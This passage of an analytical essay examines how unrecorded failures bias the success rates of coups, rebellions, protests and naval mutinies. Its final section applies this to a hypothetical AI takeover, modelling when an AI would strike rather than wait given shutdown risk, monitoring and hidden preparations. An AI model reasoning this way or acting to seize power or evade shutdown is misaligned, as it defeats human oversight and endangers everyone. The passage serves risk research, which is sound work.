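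Another possible explanation for the rise in attempts is that a ruler who hears talk of a coup creates a new force in response, and the coup follows anyway. The Strategy Bridge reports that De Bruin found no evidence that could rule this out. The same problem could hide a deterrent effect, both here and in Powell's estimates. The finding about outcomes is somewhat safer, because rulers who expect strong opposition should face more dangerous coups, which would make counterweights look less effective than they are.

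*The Myth of Coup-proofing* finds a similar limit in the Middle East and North Africa, where coups became less common between 1950 and 2013 but rulers' risk of eventually losing office to one did not fall. Coup-proofing seems to have ended the rapid series of coups seen in countries such as Syria and given rulers more years in power. A ruler who has survived for twenty years may therefore have been at risk for many of them, and his officers may still be able to remove him.

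### Using rain to study repression before protests

Governments pre-empt uprisings too, with curfews, bans on meetings and arrests of organisers. This may explain why the statistical evidence is mixed on whether governments respond to protest with repression, though nearly every theory predicts that they do.

Ritter and Conrad (2016), in *Preventing and Responding to Dissent*, argue that researchers see only the protests that repression failed to prevent. If a government bans a march and arrests the organisers, most people stay at home. Those who march anyway are unusually determined, and threats have already failed to stop them. The government may then use more force or offer concessions, so protest no longer predicts repression. A government that cannot easily repress people in advance also faces less determined groups, and is more likely to respond with force.

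To test this, Ritter and Conrad needed an instrumental variable, which here means something that affects how much people protest and could affect repression only through protest. They chose rain, because people undecided about a march may stay at home in a downpour, while police follow orders in any weather.

They used daily records from 1,159 provinces in 54 African countries from 1990 to 2012, more than six million province-days. For each day they counted acts of dissent, such as demonstrations, riots and strikes, and how many of these the government met with repression. They predicted the amount of dissent from rainfall and how urban the province was. Unlike actual dissent, the part of this prediction that comes from rainfall should not depend on what protesters expect the police to do. They then tested whether repression rose with predicted dissent.

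They had no good measure of preventive repression, so they ran this test separately for democracies and other states. They assumed democratic governments do less of it, since voters and courts can punish them for attacking citizens without an obvious reason.

Ritter and Monroe (2024) corrected errors in their earlier data, but the results barely changed. The table gives the corrected estimates for Africa.

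| Sample and method | Change in repressive responses per extra act of dissent |
|---|---|
| All provinces, without rainfall | +0.23 |
| All provinces, with rainfall | −0.09, not clearly different from zero |
| Non-democracies, with rainfall | 0.00, not clearly different from zero |
| Democracies, with rainfall | +0.27 |

The uncertainty ranges are roughly 0.14 to 0.40 for democracies and −0.11 to 0.11 for non-democracies, so they do not overlap. In the United States from 1974 to 1995, where the researchers also expected little preventive repression, the estimate was 0.30.

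The pattern is what Ritter and Conrad predicted, but rain may not affect dissent in the way they assumed. They used two measures, the amount of rain and its share of the province's yearly total. In non-democracies, more rain went with less dissent, but a larger share of the yearly total went with more dissent. Both relationships were reversed in African democracies and the United States. If rain simply kept undecided people at home, the direction of these relationships should not change with the type of government.

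Rain may also affect repression directly, for example by slowing police vehicles. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon 2025) identifies 194 possible violations of this kind in studies that use weather as an instrument, and shows that plausible violations are often large enough to overturn published results. Mellon argues that the problem affects all such studies, because researchers have used weather to explain so many different things.

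If Ritter and Conrad are right, the uprisings on record in repressive countries come mostly from people whom arrests and curfews could not stop. The success rate of these uprisings would probably overstate the chances of less determined groups. But the study measures how governments respond to dissent, not whether they fall, so it cannot show how large the overstatement is.

Pre-emption can also discourage people whom the police never approach. Braithwaite and Sudduth (2016) argue that a purge of senior officers may deter later unrest by showing that the government can identify and remove powerful opponents. People deterred this way would leave no arrest record, so even a complete list of arrests would miss part of the effect of pre-emption.

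### Did failed coups have poor odds or bad luck?

Failed coups offer some evidence about which plots the police catch. If most of them had poor odds from the start, many weak plots evidently get past the police. If most failed through bad luck instead, the plots that escape the police must be fairly strong. Harvey Kebschull's 1994 article on the lessons of failed coups, *Operation "Just Missed"*, drew attention to attempts that nearly succeeded.

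The success rate alone is not enough to tell whether attempts failed through bad luck or because they were weak to begin with. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success, every failure is bad luck. If half of all attempts have a 90% chance and half have a 10% chance, the success rate is still 50%, but nine in ten failures come from the weaker half.

There are individual cases on both sides. In November 2010, two officers who had helped Andry Rajoelina take power in Madagascar turned against him. Powell and colleagues report that the officers lacked support in the army and surrendered after three days, so their odds were probably poor at launch. In Burkina Faso in September 2015, part of the presidential guard arrested the president and prime minister and dissolved the government. The plotters gave power back on 23 September, when the army sided with protesters, after holding it for almost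 exactly the seven days that Powell and Thyne require for a success.

Zambia's failed coup of June 1990 is harder to classify. Soldiers announced on the radio that they had taken power, and crowds celebrated in the capital. This is close to what Singh recommends, but President Kenneth Kaunda stayed in power. Perhaps too few officers believed the broadcast, or perhaps the coup would have succeeded if one unit had responded slightly differently.

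Narrow failures are also easy to misread. Historians of a failed coup look for the mistake that ruined it, such as an unguarded bridge or an officer who arrived late. Successful plotters probably make similar mistakes, but nobody has much reason to investigate them. To learn how much a mistake matters, a researcher would have to compare failures with successes in which the plotters made the same one.

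Comparisons across many coups suggest that the odds at launch matter. War on the Rocks reports Singh's finding that coups led by higher-ranking officers are more likely to succeed, and De Bruin finds that counterweights make success less likely. Plotters could know their leaders' rank and whether they faced counterweights before they acted. A fair number of failures therefore probably came from attempts whose odds were visibly worse than average, which means that the police fail to stop some weak plots.

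### Which plots do the police mostly catch?

On balance, the evidence weakly suggests that governments tend to stop the more dangerous plots. If so, the observed success rate is lower than it would be without arrests. Large conspiracies are more likely to leak, dictators tend to purge powerful people, and weak plots still go ahead. But Sudduth's results on timing suggest that rulers avoid confronting officers when those officers are strong. None of these studies compares the plots that governments stopped with those that went ahead.

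Stopping plots early could greatly change the observed success rate. In Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, 13 of 22 attempts (59%) succeeded, and the archives contained another 40 plots and rumours. If all 40 had gone ahead, about 34% of all attempts would have succeeded if each of the 40 had a 20% chance, and 73% if each had an 80% chance. The true range is narrower, because some plotters gave up without police intervention and some plots may never have existed.

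Better records of discovered plots could narrow it further. For each plot, researchers would need to know the leader's rank, how many units had agreed to join, whether the plotters had set a date, and whether they gave up or the police stopped them. Researchers could then use launched attempts to estimate how rank and the number of units affect success, and apply those estimates to the plots the police stopped. They would need sources other than the government, since a ruler who invents a plot will also exaggerate its size.

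The Cline Center records what kind of people were involved in each conspiracy and attempt, so researchers may already be able to make a rough comparison of the two. The comparison would be more convincing if they also recorded how the police discovered each plot. Plots that come to light by accident, say because a courier crashes his car with the plans inside, are closer to a fair sample of all plots than those that informers betray. If the accidentally discovered plots turned out to be larger and better led than the attempts that went ahead, arrests would probably be removing the dangerous ones. But large plots are also more likely to come to light by accident because they have more couriers, so the comparison would have to allow for size.

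## Rebellions, mutinies and protest movements that left few records

A coup attempt usually becomes visible on its first day, because the plotters start by seizing something important in the capital. An uprising can start with twenty men in a village or a few hundred people in a square, and most datasets leave it out until it has killed enough people or drawn a large enough crowd. Both rebels and coup plotters abandon plans and get arrested, but many uprisings also go unrecorded after they have begun. The recorded ones did well early on, so uprisings look stronger than they usually are.

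### Sixteen rebel groups in Uganda

The best evidence of how many attempts go unrecorded comes from Uganda. Yoweri Museveni seized power there in January 1986 at the head of a rebel army, and other rebel groups tried to overthrow him over the next two decades. The political scientist Janet Lewis tried to find all of them, including those that lasted only weeks. Uganda suited this work because its amnesty law lets former rebels talk freely if they have renounced violence. *Ethnic Grievances or Ethnic Networks?* (Larson and Lewis 2014) describes about 14 months of fieldwork between 2009 and 2011, which combined files from Uganda's Amnesty Commission with the accounts of former rebels, intelligence officers, officials and villagers. Lewis's research poster, *Initiating Insurgency*, reports more than 230 interviews.

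Lewis counted a group once it had a command structure and had carried out, or explicitly planned, an act of violence against the state. Sixteen groups qualified, and all wanted to take over the central government. She called a group viable if it kept at least 100 troops at a base in Uganda for at least three months. The Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), the Holy Spirit Movement, the Uganda People's Army and the Allied Democratic Forces were the only viable groups. None of the other twelve held a base for more than a month or two before the government destroyed the group or drove it across a border.

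In *How Insurgency Begins* (2020), Lewis compares her list with two standard datasets. The UCDP/PRIO dataset, from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, includes a conflict only if news media report at least 25 battle deaths in a calendar year. Correlates of War requires far more deaths.

| List | Ugandan groups formed since 1986 | Viable groups | Share viable |
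|---|---|---|---|
| Correlates of War | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| UCDP/PRIO | 7 | at most 4 | at most 57% |
| Lewis | 16 | 4 | 25% |

The 57% figure is correct only if all four viable groups are among the seven. Someone who relied on that list could conclude that a new rebel group will probably become a serious threat, although three out of four did not. None of the sixteen groups, including the viable ones, overthrew Museveni, so the success rate is zero on all three lists if success means taking power.

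Even the 25% depends on who counts the groups. *Uganda strategic conflict analysis*, published by the Swedish development agency Sida, puts the number of armed groups active since 1986 at 22 rather than 16. If the six extra groups all failed early, the viable share falls to 18%. The sample is also small. If 16 groups in another country each had the same one-in-four chance of becoming viable, it would not be surprising to find two viable groups, or six.

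The omission of Ugandan groups is probably typical of the region. Lewis also compiled a list of 83 armed groups in central and eastern Africa between 1997 and 2015, and only 32% of them appear in the UCDP/PRIO data, according to a note on the book by Gjerløw, a researcher at the Oslo institute. If none of the missing groups became viable, the share of viable groups in those data would be about three times the true share. Such omissions could affect many findings, because 147 of the 189 quantitative articles on civil conflict that Lewis reviewed in ten leading journals relied on UCDP/PRIO, Correlates of War or one of two similar datasets.

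The datasets can also miss the early years of groups they do include. The LRA formed in 1988, but Correlates of War dates its conflict from 1993. A researcher who uses the later date to study how long rebellions last starts counting after the LRA has already survived the stage at which most Ugandan groups failed.

### Why a few groups survived

New rebel groups are small and badly armed, so a few informers can destroy them. Lewis argues that villagers keep quiet if they think the rebels are capable and their cause is just, and that they learn about both mainly from relatives. Where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, marriages connect families many miles apart, and favourable rumours about the rebels travel far. In mixed areas, the rumours tend not to spread from one group to another, and people who have not heard them have less reason to protect the rebels. According to *Kinship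 and insurgency* (Merriman, 2020), a report on one of Lewis's talks, she studied two villages and found that news spread eight times more widely in the homogeneous one.

The sixteen groups fit this explanation, since only those that started in ethnically homogeneous areas became viable. Larson and Lewis measure diversity as the chance that two residents picked at random belong to different ethnic groups. Diversity averaged 20% where viable groups started and 47% where the others did, a gap that would arise by luck about 3% of the time.

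Douek (2024), in the review *Janet I. Lewis. How Insurgency Begins*, doubts that kinship matters mainly because it spreads news, since relatives also share memories and loyalties. Either explanation would produce the same pattern of survival, so the sixteen cases cannot show which is right. Douek also objects that Lewis's study covers only weak states, which are especially vulnerable to rebellion. If that is right, fewer than one in four new groups should survive in stronger states.

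Leaving out the early failures can also mislead researchers about why people rebel. The four surviving groups all came from homogeneous areas, so someone who saw only those groups might conclude that ethnic grievances drive people to take up arms. Lewis (2017), in *How Does Ethnic Rebellion Start?*, argues that ethnic mobilisation mattered only after groups had formed. Larson and Lewis found no clear link between where groups started and local diversity, poverty, terrain or distance from a border. But so few groups started that their tests could easily have missed a moderate effect.

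The founders did not favour homogeneous areas, although their odds were best there. Larson and Lewis suggest that they could start only where they already had contacts they trusted. Starting was also fairly easy. Lewis (2012) argues in *How Rebellion Begins* that weak states barely monitor their territory outside the capital, so small secret groups form more often than most theories predict.

Most of the former leaders said they had believed they could win. Many cited Museveni, who had begun his rebellion with 26 men, and the general feeling was "If Museveni could do it, why couldn't I?" They judged their chances from a famous success and had probably never heard of most of the rebellions that collapsed. Someone who trusts a dataset that omits rebellions that failed early makes the same mistake. The leaders' memories of what they believed twenty years earlier may be unreliable. The interviews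 also could not show how many other people had considered rebelling and decided the odds were too poor.

Museveni eventually made rebellion much less attractive. By 2020 every village had a security representative, and Uganda had no active rebel groups. Merriman reports Lewis's view that nobody bothers to start one any more. A country might have almost no failed rebellions on record because its government is this well informed, or because nobody wants to overthrow it.

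### Movements that must reach a minimum size

Most statistics on the success of mass movements come from Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes (NAVCO), a data project led by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. The version used in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, has 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006. Nearly all of them sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. To be included, a campaign must have at least 1,000 observed participants and involve a series of linked actions, so a single march doesn't count. It is counted as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak and clearly helped to bring about the result. Chenoweth and Stephan drew partly on Correlates of War for armed campaigns, so those campaigns had usually also met a minimum number of deaths.

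A newer dataset includes movements with more modest aims, such as a change in economic policy. *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* (Chenoweth and Kang, 2026) describes 2,734 episodes from 1955 to 2018, each of which lasted over a week and involved at least a thousand people. The time limit leaves out movements that the police crush within a week, as well as those that win within a week, which are surely rarer.

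The Foundations of Rebel Group Emergence (FORGE) data record when about 430 rebel groups formed and which earlier organisations they came from. FORGE takes its groups from UCDP's conflict data, so it covers only rebels who went on to fight a conflict with at least 25 deaths in a year. A researcher can use it to trace a rebel army back to a student movement, but not to count the student movements that tried to form an army and failed.

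Counting only movements above a minimum size raises the measured success rate, because movements with good prospects attract more people and weak ones tend to stay below the limit. The resulting rate may be accurate for movements of a thousand people, but it will mislead an organiser who has fifty.

People also join movements that are already winning. Suppose that 200 movements have 900 members each and an even chance of success. As victory approaches, bystanders join the 100 winners and push them all past 1,000 members. Only 25 of the losers get that big. A dataset that includes only movements with more than 1,000 members would contain 125 movements, 80% of them successful, although the true rate is 50% and size had no effect on who won.

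The campaigns missing from NAVCO do seem to be mostly failures. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, points out that one of NAVCO's main sources for unarmed campaigns was a study of transitions to democracy, so it consisted mostly of successes. Another source covered "major examples" that its compilers could find in English in British libraries. Fabrice Lehoucq found eleven unarmed campaigns in South America that he thought NAVCO should have included, of which only three had succeeded.

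Chenoweth and Stephan's fullest statistical models include 50 unarmed campaigns, of which 29 (58%) succeeded. Adding Lehoucq's eleven campaigns lowers the rate to 52%. If researchers found another 22 on other continents with the same success rate as Lehoucq's, the overall rate would fall to 46%. The models cover only 134 of the 323 campaigns because the rest lack data on at least one variable. The excluded campaigns include 28 unarmed failures and some successes, so missing data may have removed more failures than the entry rules did.

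Chenoweth and Stephan anticipated much of this criticism. They discussed the risk of missing campaigns that never matured, and they checked their list against encyclopedias, case studies and the opinions of about a dozen experts. In a 2016 reply to Lehoucq, Chenoweth accepted that the first version had missed some cases, as first versions usually do, but suggested that Lehoucq might have used different rules for including cases. This is a fair point, because a looser rule would add small failures without exposing any error in the original list, but it leaves open how often small movements win.

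NAVCO's later versions partly address that question. Waging Nonviolence's *New data offers insights into the dynamics of nonviolent resistance* (2018) explains that version 3.0 records individual events, including small-scale resistance that never led to a major campaign. Collecting this data is so laborious that version 3.0 covers only 21 countries from 1991 to 2012, with more than 120,000 events. The compilers chose those countries because campaigns had occurred there, so the dataset still omits countries where every movement stayed small.

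Better coverage could also create a false trend. *Updating Nonviolent Campaigns*, which introduces the NAVCO 2.1 dataset, reports that the success rate of unarmed campaigns has declined since 2001. Governments may have become better at defeating these campaigns, but online news and social media have also made small failures easier to find. The decline may therefore partly reflect better records, as with the decline in the success rate of African coups.

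### When people hide their discontent

Many of the people who will decide whether an uprising succeeds hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran uses this in *Now Out of Never* (1991) to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. People who dislike a government often praise it in public because opposing it is dangerous. The danger falls as more people protest, so each person will join once the protest is large enough for him.

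Kuran illustrates this with a society of ten people. One protests whatever happens, and one always supports the government. The other eight will each join once a certain share of the population is protesting: 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. At first only one person protests, because nobody else will join at 10%. Then someone who was waiting for 20% has a bad experience at a government office and becomes willing to join at 10%. He joins, which raises the share to 20% and brings in the next person, and soon nine of the ten are protesting.

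A second society differs only in that the third person will join once 30% of the population is protesting, instead of 20%. After the same bad experience, two people protest and nothing more happens. The two societies looked identical beforehand, and neither the police nor the protesters could have known which was close to a revolution. A dataset that included only protests by at least 30% of the population would contain the first society and omit the second.

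This weakens strategic selection. In the colonel's example, plotters succeeded half the time because they could tell good opportunities from bad ones. If they couldn't do this at all, a realistic plotter would put every opportunity at the average of 20% and not act. Only those desperate enough to accept 20% and those who overrated their chances would act. Since neither group could pick a good moment, they would succeed 20% of the time, the same as if everyone had tried. Protest leaders presumably know something about their odds, so their success rate would be between 20% and 50%. That would still be closer to the unselected odds than the coup rate is, provided that someone recorded the small failures.

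Survey evidence supports Kuran's claim that people did not expect the revolutions. In early 1990 a polling institute asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, 18% said yes but not so fast, and 76% said it had completely surprised them. People usually exaggerate how well they foresaw events, so the true share who were surprised may be higher.

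Although events in early 1989 came as a surprise, protesters in Leipzig and Prague could see by the autumn that their chances had improved. By then Poland had a government led by the opposition, Hungary had opened its border, and Soviet troops had stayed in their barracks. Selection may therefore have been weak for the first movements and stronger for the later ones.

### Ships that did not mutiny

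Researchers cannot list everyone who might have started a protest, but the Royal Navy kept records of its ships whether or not their crews rebelled. *Grievances and the Genesis of Rebellion*, by Michael Hechter, Steven Pfaff and Patrick Underwood (2016), used these records to study mutinies between 1740 and 1820 in which crews seized control of their ships. The study used a case-control design, which compares cases of a rare event with a sample of similar situations in which it did not happen, and drew its controls from a database of Royal Navy voyages.

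In an invented example, 30 of 50 mutinies followed an outbreak of disease. Disease may have caused mutiny, or it may simply have been common at sea, so we also need to know how often it broke out on peaceful voyages. Suppose we take a random sample of 200 of the 10,000 peaceful voyages as controls, and 40 of them had an outbreak. We can then estimate that about 2,000 peaceful voyages had disease and 8,000 did not. Mutiny therefore occurred on about 1.5% of voyages with disease and 0.25% of those without, which makes it about six times as common when disease broke out.

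Hechter and colleagues distinguish the hardships that sailors expected, such as harsh discipline, from those they did not, such as a captain's failure to look after a sick crew. Mutiny was most likely when crews suffered both. This suggests that anger strongly influenced when crews rebelled, but they may still have weighed their odds. Like plotters who expect dismissal, miserable crews may have accepted a poorer chance, which would lower their success rate. But a shared grievance could also improve a mutiny's chances by bringing in more of the crew, so the net effect on success is unclear.

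The naval records come closer than country-years to a count of opportunities, because each voyage put one crew under one captain. They still contain little about mutinies that sailors discussed but abandoned. A captain who settled a dispute quietly had good reason to keep it out of his log. If a mutiny counts only once the crew has taken the ship, a rising that the officers put down within minutes may be missing, much like a rebel group that collapses before the fighting has killed 25 people.

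### A conspiracy known from its prosecutors

In 1822 the authorities in Charleston, South Carolina, hanged 35 Black men for planning a slave uprising. They identified the leader as Denmark Vesey, a carpenter who had bought his freedom. Contemporaries estimated that the plot had up to 9,000 recruits, and historians long treated it as one of the largest slave conspiracies in American history. Nearly all the evidence comes from the court that convicted the men.

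Michael Johnson (2001), in *Denmark Vesey and His Co-Conspirators*, compared the court's published report with the surviving manuscripts of the testimony. He concluded that the judges had largely created the conspiracy by pressing frightened prisoners until they confirmed what the court already believed. Some witnesses saved their lives by testifying. Other historians, including Douglas Egerton and Robert Paquette, maintain that the plot was real.

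In *Power and Confession* (2011), James Spady looked for testimony that would be credible even by Johnson's standards, and found it in the statements of two enslaved men, George Wilson and Joe LaRoche. Both came forward early and were not in prison when they spoke, and LaRoche risked incriminating himself. Spady concludes that a group of men really were preparing to rise, though perhaps far fewer than the court believed. This reading seems the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on the later confessions.

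A dataset of plots would probably give Vesey's conspiracy one line, as a failure. That entry would be correct if Spady is right, but not if Johnson is. Even a correct entry would reveal almost nothing about the conspiracy's chances, since a few dozen men would have had very different odds of taking Charleston than an army of 9,000. The court had hanged 35 people, so it had an obvious reason to prefer the larger number. The prisoners' denials don't settle the matter, because guilty and innocent men had the same reason to deny everything. Physical evidence might have helped, but Richard Wade noted in 1964 that the authorities had found no store of weapons. Their absence is consistent with a plot invented in the courtroom, but also with a real one whose members planned to seize weapons on the night.

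## Correcting a human success rate for an AI that weighs its odds

No AI system is known to have tried to overthrow a government, so anyone who wants a figure for the risk has to take it from other cases. These figures measure very different things, and hardly any of them measure the chance that an attempt would succeed.

### What historical comparisons estimate

Freitas-Groff uses six classes of past cases, including newly dominant species, major inventions and defective products, to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction by 2070. The estimates range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the classes are combined. In a separate estimate, AI would come to control between 5% and 60% of humanity's current resources, with averages of about 16% to 26%.

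None of the six classes consists of coups or rebellions, and neither estimate is conditional on an attempt. A 4% chance of extinction could mean a 4% chance of an attack that always works, or a 40% chance of an attack that works one time in ten. Some of the cases involve no attempt; human hunters, for example, helped wipe out many large animals without trying to take power from them. The resource figure is also a share rather than a probability, so 20% might mean AI ends up with a fifth of everything, or that it has a one-in-five chance of ending up with all of it.

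For the class of past inventions, the estimate depends heavily on how many of them someone thinks looked threatening. No invention has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff uses a standard formula for events that have never happened. After n threatening inventions without an extinction, the formula gives a chance of 0.5 ÷ (n + 1) that the next one causes extinction, which is 4.5% after ten inventions and 0.5% after a hundred.

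Some sceptics of AI takeover start instead from how power is usually distributed. Wealth, company revenue and national power are all unequal, but one person, firm or country rarely holds more than 80% of the total, so they conclude that a single AI, or a united group of AIs, probably won't either. This approach estimates how much the strongest party holds at a typical moment, but it doesn't measure what happens when somebody tries to take the rest. The estimate also depends heavily on which kinds of power are counted. In most countries a single organisation, the state, controls most of the armed force, and a successful coup transfers that control in a few days.

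The Mamluks of medieval Egypt are a closer parallel. The sultans bought boys, mostly Turkic, as slaves, trained them for years as soldiers, converted them to Islam and then freed them. The training was meant to make them loyal. In 1250 the new sultan, Turanshah, threatened the senior Mamluks' positions, and they killed him. Mamluk sultans then ruled Egypt until 1517.

The Mamluk revolt shows that servants trained for loyalty can overthrow their masters, but we can't infer from it how often they do, because people cite it, like the conquests of Cortés and Pizarro, for having succeeded. To calculate a success rate, we would also have to count the slave soldiers who rebelled and lost. For a rate per opportunity, we would also have to include those who could have rebelled but stayed loyal. The Mamluks also acted under threat, so they may have accepted worse odds than they would have a year earlier.

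### Would an AI wait until it was likely to win?

A calculating AI estimates its chance of success and acts only when it expects to gain more by acting than by waiting. If it judges well, we might never see it fail. *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) asks what kind of event would make governments and researchers take the danger much more seriously. A failed takeover would probably do so, but Kokotajlo thinks one is unlikely because only a narrow range of ability separates an AI too weak to do frightening damage from one too strong to fail. An AI within that range would probably know it was there and wait.

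People who make this argument sometimes compare the AI to a ship's crew. Sailors who plan a mutiny keep quiet until enough of them have joined, so the captain isn't warned by a series of small failed mutinies. The same could happen with AI even if its abilities improved gradually, as long as it became good at hiding its intentions and judging its chances before it became able to win.

Real crews were less patient, since anger seems to have decided when many Royal Navy mutinies broke out. An AI might not get angry, but it could still have a reason to act early. Kokotajlo describes the main exception, an AI with little to gain by waiting that makes an attempt it knows has only a 1% chance of succeeding. He put the chance of something like this happening at about 5%.

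The threshold formula from the colonel's example shows when such a gamble makes sense. Suppose that waiting means making an attempt later, with a chance of success q. Suppose also that with probability d someone shuts the AI down first, which is as bad for it as a failed attempt. The value of waiting is then

S = (1 − d) × [qB − (1 − q)C] − dC

and putting this into the formula for the attempt threshold gives

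threshold = (1 − d) × q

The gain from success, B, and the loss from failure, C, cancel out. If an AI expects a 90% chance of success next year and a 50% risk of being shut down before then, it should act now only if its present chance of success is at least 45%. If the risk of shutdown is 80%, the threshold falls to 18%.

A larger prize makes a later attempt more valuable too, so it gives an AI no extra reason to hurry unless waiting has its own disadvantages. This answers the common argument that an AI with vast ambitions would gamble on tiny odds because the prize is so large. An AI that expects a 50% chance later would take a 1% chance now only if it were at least 98% sure of being shut down in the meantime. An AI might plausibly be that sure, since AI companies regularly replace their models. An older model could also expect a more capable AI with different goals to act first.

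The waiting argument is weaker if there are many AIs and they make independent mistakes. Suppose there are 1,000 AIs, and each one's true chance of success is 40%, but it will act only if it estimates that chance at 80% or more. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Each AI has only about a 1 in 2,300 chance of overestimating its chance by enough to act, but the chance that at least one acts is about 35%. The attempt would come from the most overconfident of them, and it would probably fail.

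Copies of one model, however, may all make the same mistake. If their errors are identical, 1,000 copies are no more likely than one to make a premature attempt. But if they misjudge, they will all act at once, and 1,000 AIs acting together may have a much better than 40% chance of success. Whether failed attempts come first therefore depends partly on how similar the AIs are.

### Correcting the rate step by step

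Anyone applying the human record to a calculating AI should first decide which rate they need. Someone who has just discovered an AI trying to take power needs the success rate per attempt. A government deciding whether to allow a powerful AI into its armed forces needs the chance that the AI will take power over some period, which also depends on how many opportunities it gets and how often it acts on them.

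The next step is to correct for selection in the human record, as far as the data allow. This step is already very uncertain, because Zhu's estimates imply a success rate between 3% and 20% if somebody had tried in every country-year, and other assumptions that fit the same record give up to 80%.

Even a precise average would not be enough to predict how often an AI with a high threshold would act or succeed, because it would act only on the best opportunities. In the colonel's example, the average chance across all opportunities is 20%, and one opportunity in 625 offers a chance of at least 80%. The average would also be 20% if a fifth of opportunities were certain to succeed and the rest were certain to fail. An AI that waits for an 80% chance would then act on one opportunity in five and always succeed.

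The third step replaces the human threshold with the AI's. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, explains why this is harder than many arguments about AI risk assume. If an AI could take over easily and with near certainty, even a slight preference for taking over might be enough to make it try. If its chance is well below 100%, its decision also depends on how bad failure would be for it and how much better success would be than its best peaceful alternative. These are C, B and S in the colonel's example. Carlsmith adds that the AI may also object to things it would have to do to take over, such as lying to people or harming them.

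Comparing two AIs that differ only in S shows how much the threshold matters. Both have the colonel's opportunities, his gain of 5 and his loss of 3. A patient AI expects an 80% chance of success later and no risk of shutdown before then, so its S is 3.4 and its threshold is 80%. A threatened AI expects that if it waits, it has only a 10% chance of surviving to make an attempt, which would have even odds. Its S is −2.6 and its threshold is 5%.

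| Who decides | Threshold | Share of opportunities taken | Success per attempt | Success per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human plotters | 37.5% | 15% | 50% | 7.6% |
| Patient AI | 80% | 0.16% | 84% | 0.13% |
| Threatened AI | 5% | 81% | 24% | 20% |

The patient AI wins most of its attempts but hardly ever makes one, so the threatened AI takes power about 145 times as often per opportunity, even though it loses three attempts out of four. A forecaster who started from the human success rate of 50% would underestimate the patient AI's chance of winning an attempt and overestimate the threatened AI's. To tell which error applied, the forecaster would need to know what the AI expects to happen if it waits.

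The fourth step replaces the colonel's opportunities with the AI's. A colonel has to persuade other officers, get past the presidential guard and keep the plan secret. An AI might run the communications that the guard depends on, or have thousands of copies that need no persuading. Or it might be worse placed than the colonel, with no troops and no way to act unnoticed. For a much stronger AI, suppose its chances of success are the mirror image of the colonel's, with a density of 4p³ and an average of 80%.

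| Who decides | Share of opportunities taken | Success per attempt | Success per opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with the human threshold | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| Patient AI | 59% | 91% | 54% |
| Threatened AI | Nearly 100% | 80% | 80% |

The patient AI's success rate per attempt has risen only from 84% to 91%, but it now acts on 59% of opportunities instead of 0.16%, so its success rate per opportunity is about 400 times higher. The success rate per attempt reflects almost none of this change, just as it would reflect little of the effect of a new presidential guard on human plotters.

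The human success rate depends on both the odds people require before they act and the opportunities they have. The same method applies to an AI, but the AI's own threshold and opportunities replace the human ones, so the human rate is no longer part of the calculation.

### Monitoring, mistakes and repeated chances

The tables treat each opportunity separately, but an AI may get many. Suppose that an AI faces 1,000 of the original, mostly poor opportunities, that their chances of success are independent, and that a single failure leads to permanent shutdown. The patient AI has about an 80% chance of finding an opportunity it will accept, and a 67% chance overall of taking power. The threatened AI acts almost immediately and takes power 24% of the time. The patient AI is therefore more dangerous over 1,000 opportunities, even though the threatened AI was far more dangerous per opportunity.

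Treating each day as an independent chance is a strong assumption here. If the same security system protects the same computers every day, an AI that has a poor chance on Monday will probably have one on Tuesday too, and 1,000 days may amount to only a handful of separate opportunities. A model that its developers replace after six months may not get many opportunities either. But an AI's chances may also improve, for example if a government gives it control of more systems.

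Monitoring stops some attempts before launch, as the police do in the human case, but it also makes waiting more dangerous. Suppose that monitoring gives the patient AI a 50% risk of shutdown while it waits. Its threshold for acting falls from 80% to 40%, so it prepares to act on 13% of opportunities, and those attempts would succeed 52% of the time if none were stopped. If the monitors also catch half of its preparations, it takes power on about 3.4% of opportunities, compared with 0.13% without monitoring.

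Monitoring still makes the overall risk smaller, though it brings the risk earlier. Over 1,000 opportunities, the AI's chance of ever taking power falls from 67% to at most 26%, because it acts sooner, with poorer odds, and somebody catches it half the time. Monitoring also produces more failures for people to learn from, but an AI that hid its preparations well could escape much of this effect.

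Misjudgement has a similar effect, because a high threshold protects an AI from bad gambles only if its estimates are good. If the patient AI overrates every chance by 20 percentage points, it acts when its true chance is as low as 60%. It makes 16 times as many attempts and wins 68% of them instead of 84%. Errors that average to zero also lower the success rate, as they do for human plotters, because overestimates lead to more attempts than underestimates do.

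### Would an AI want power?

All of this assumes that the AI would value success. The usual argument for this is that power helps with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025) tests that argument mathematically in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* In the model, each of an agent's options leads to a set of lotteries, and each lottery gives a probability to every possible outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from a larger set. Tarsney then considers agents with randomly generated goals, so that every outcome is equally likely to be the one the agent wants.

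If one option offers every lottery that another does and some more, a random agent is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent will almost certainly prefer it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. For example, more money might improve an agent's chance of success whatever its goal.

Real choices seldom fit either description, because each option usually lacks something the other offers. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. The proof compares two kinds of control. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 25% and leaves the others at about 8% each.

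An agent that is happy with every outcome but one will take the first option, which is certain to satisfy it, over the second, which would satisfy it 92% of the time. An agent that wants just one of the ten outcomes will take the second option, because it gives a 25% chance of that outcome rather than 11%. Neither option gives more power in a sense that matters to both agents, so we can't predict which one an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

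The argument from power is stronger for an AI that could get nearly absolute power, since that would let it bring about almost any outcome it wanted. Tarsney adds that even such an AI might not seek power if it already expected a good outcome or if seeking power had serious drawbacks. These conditions correspond to a high S and a high C in the colonel's example.

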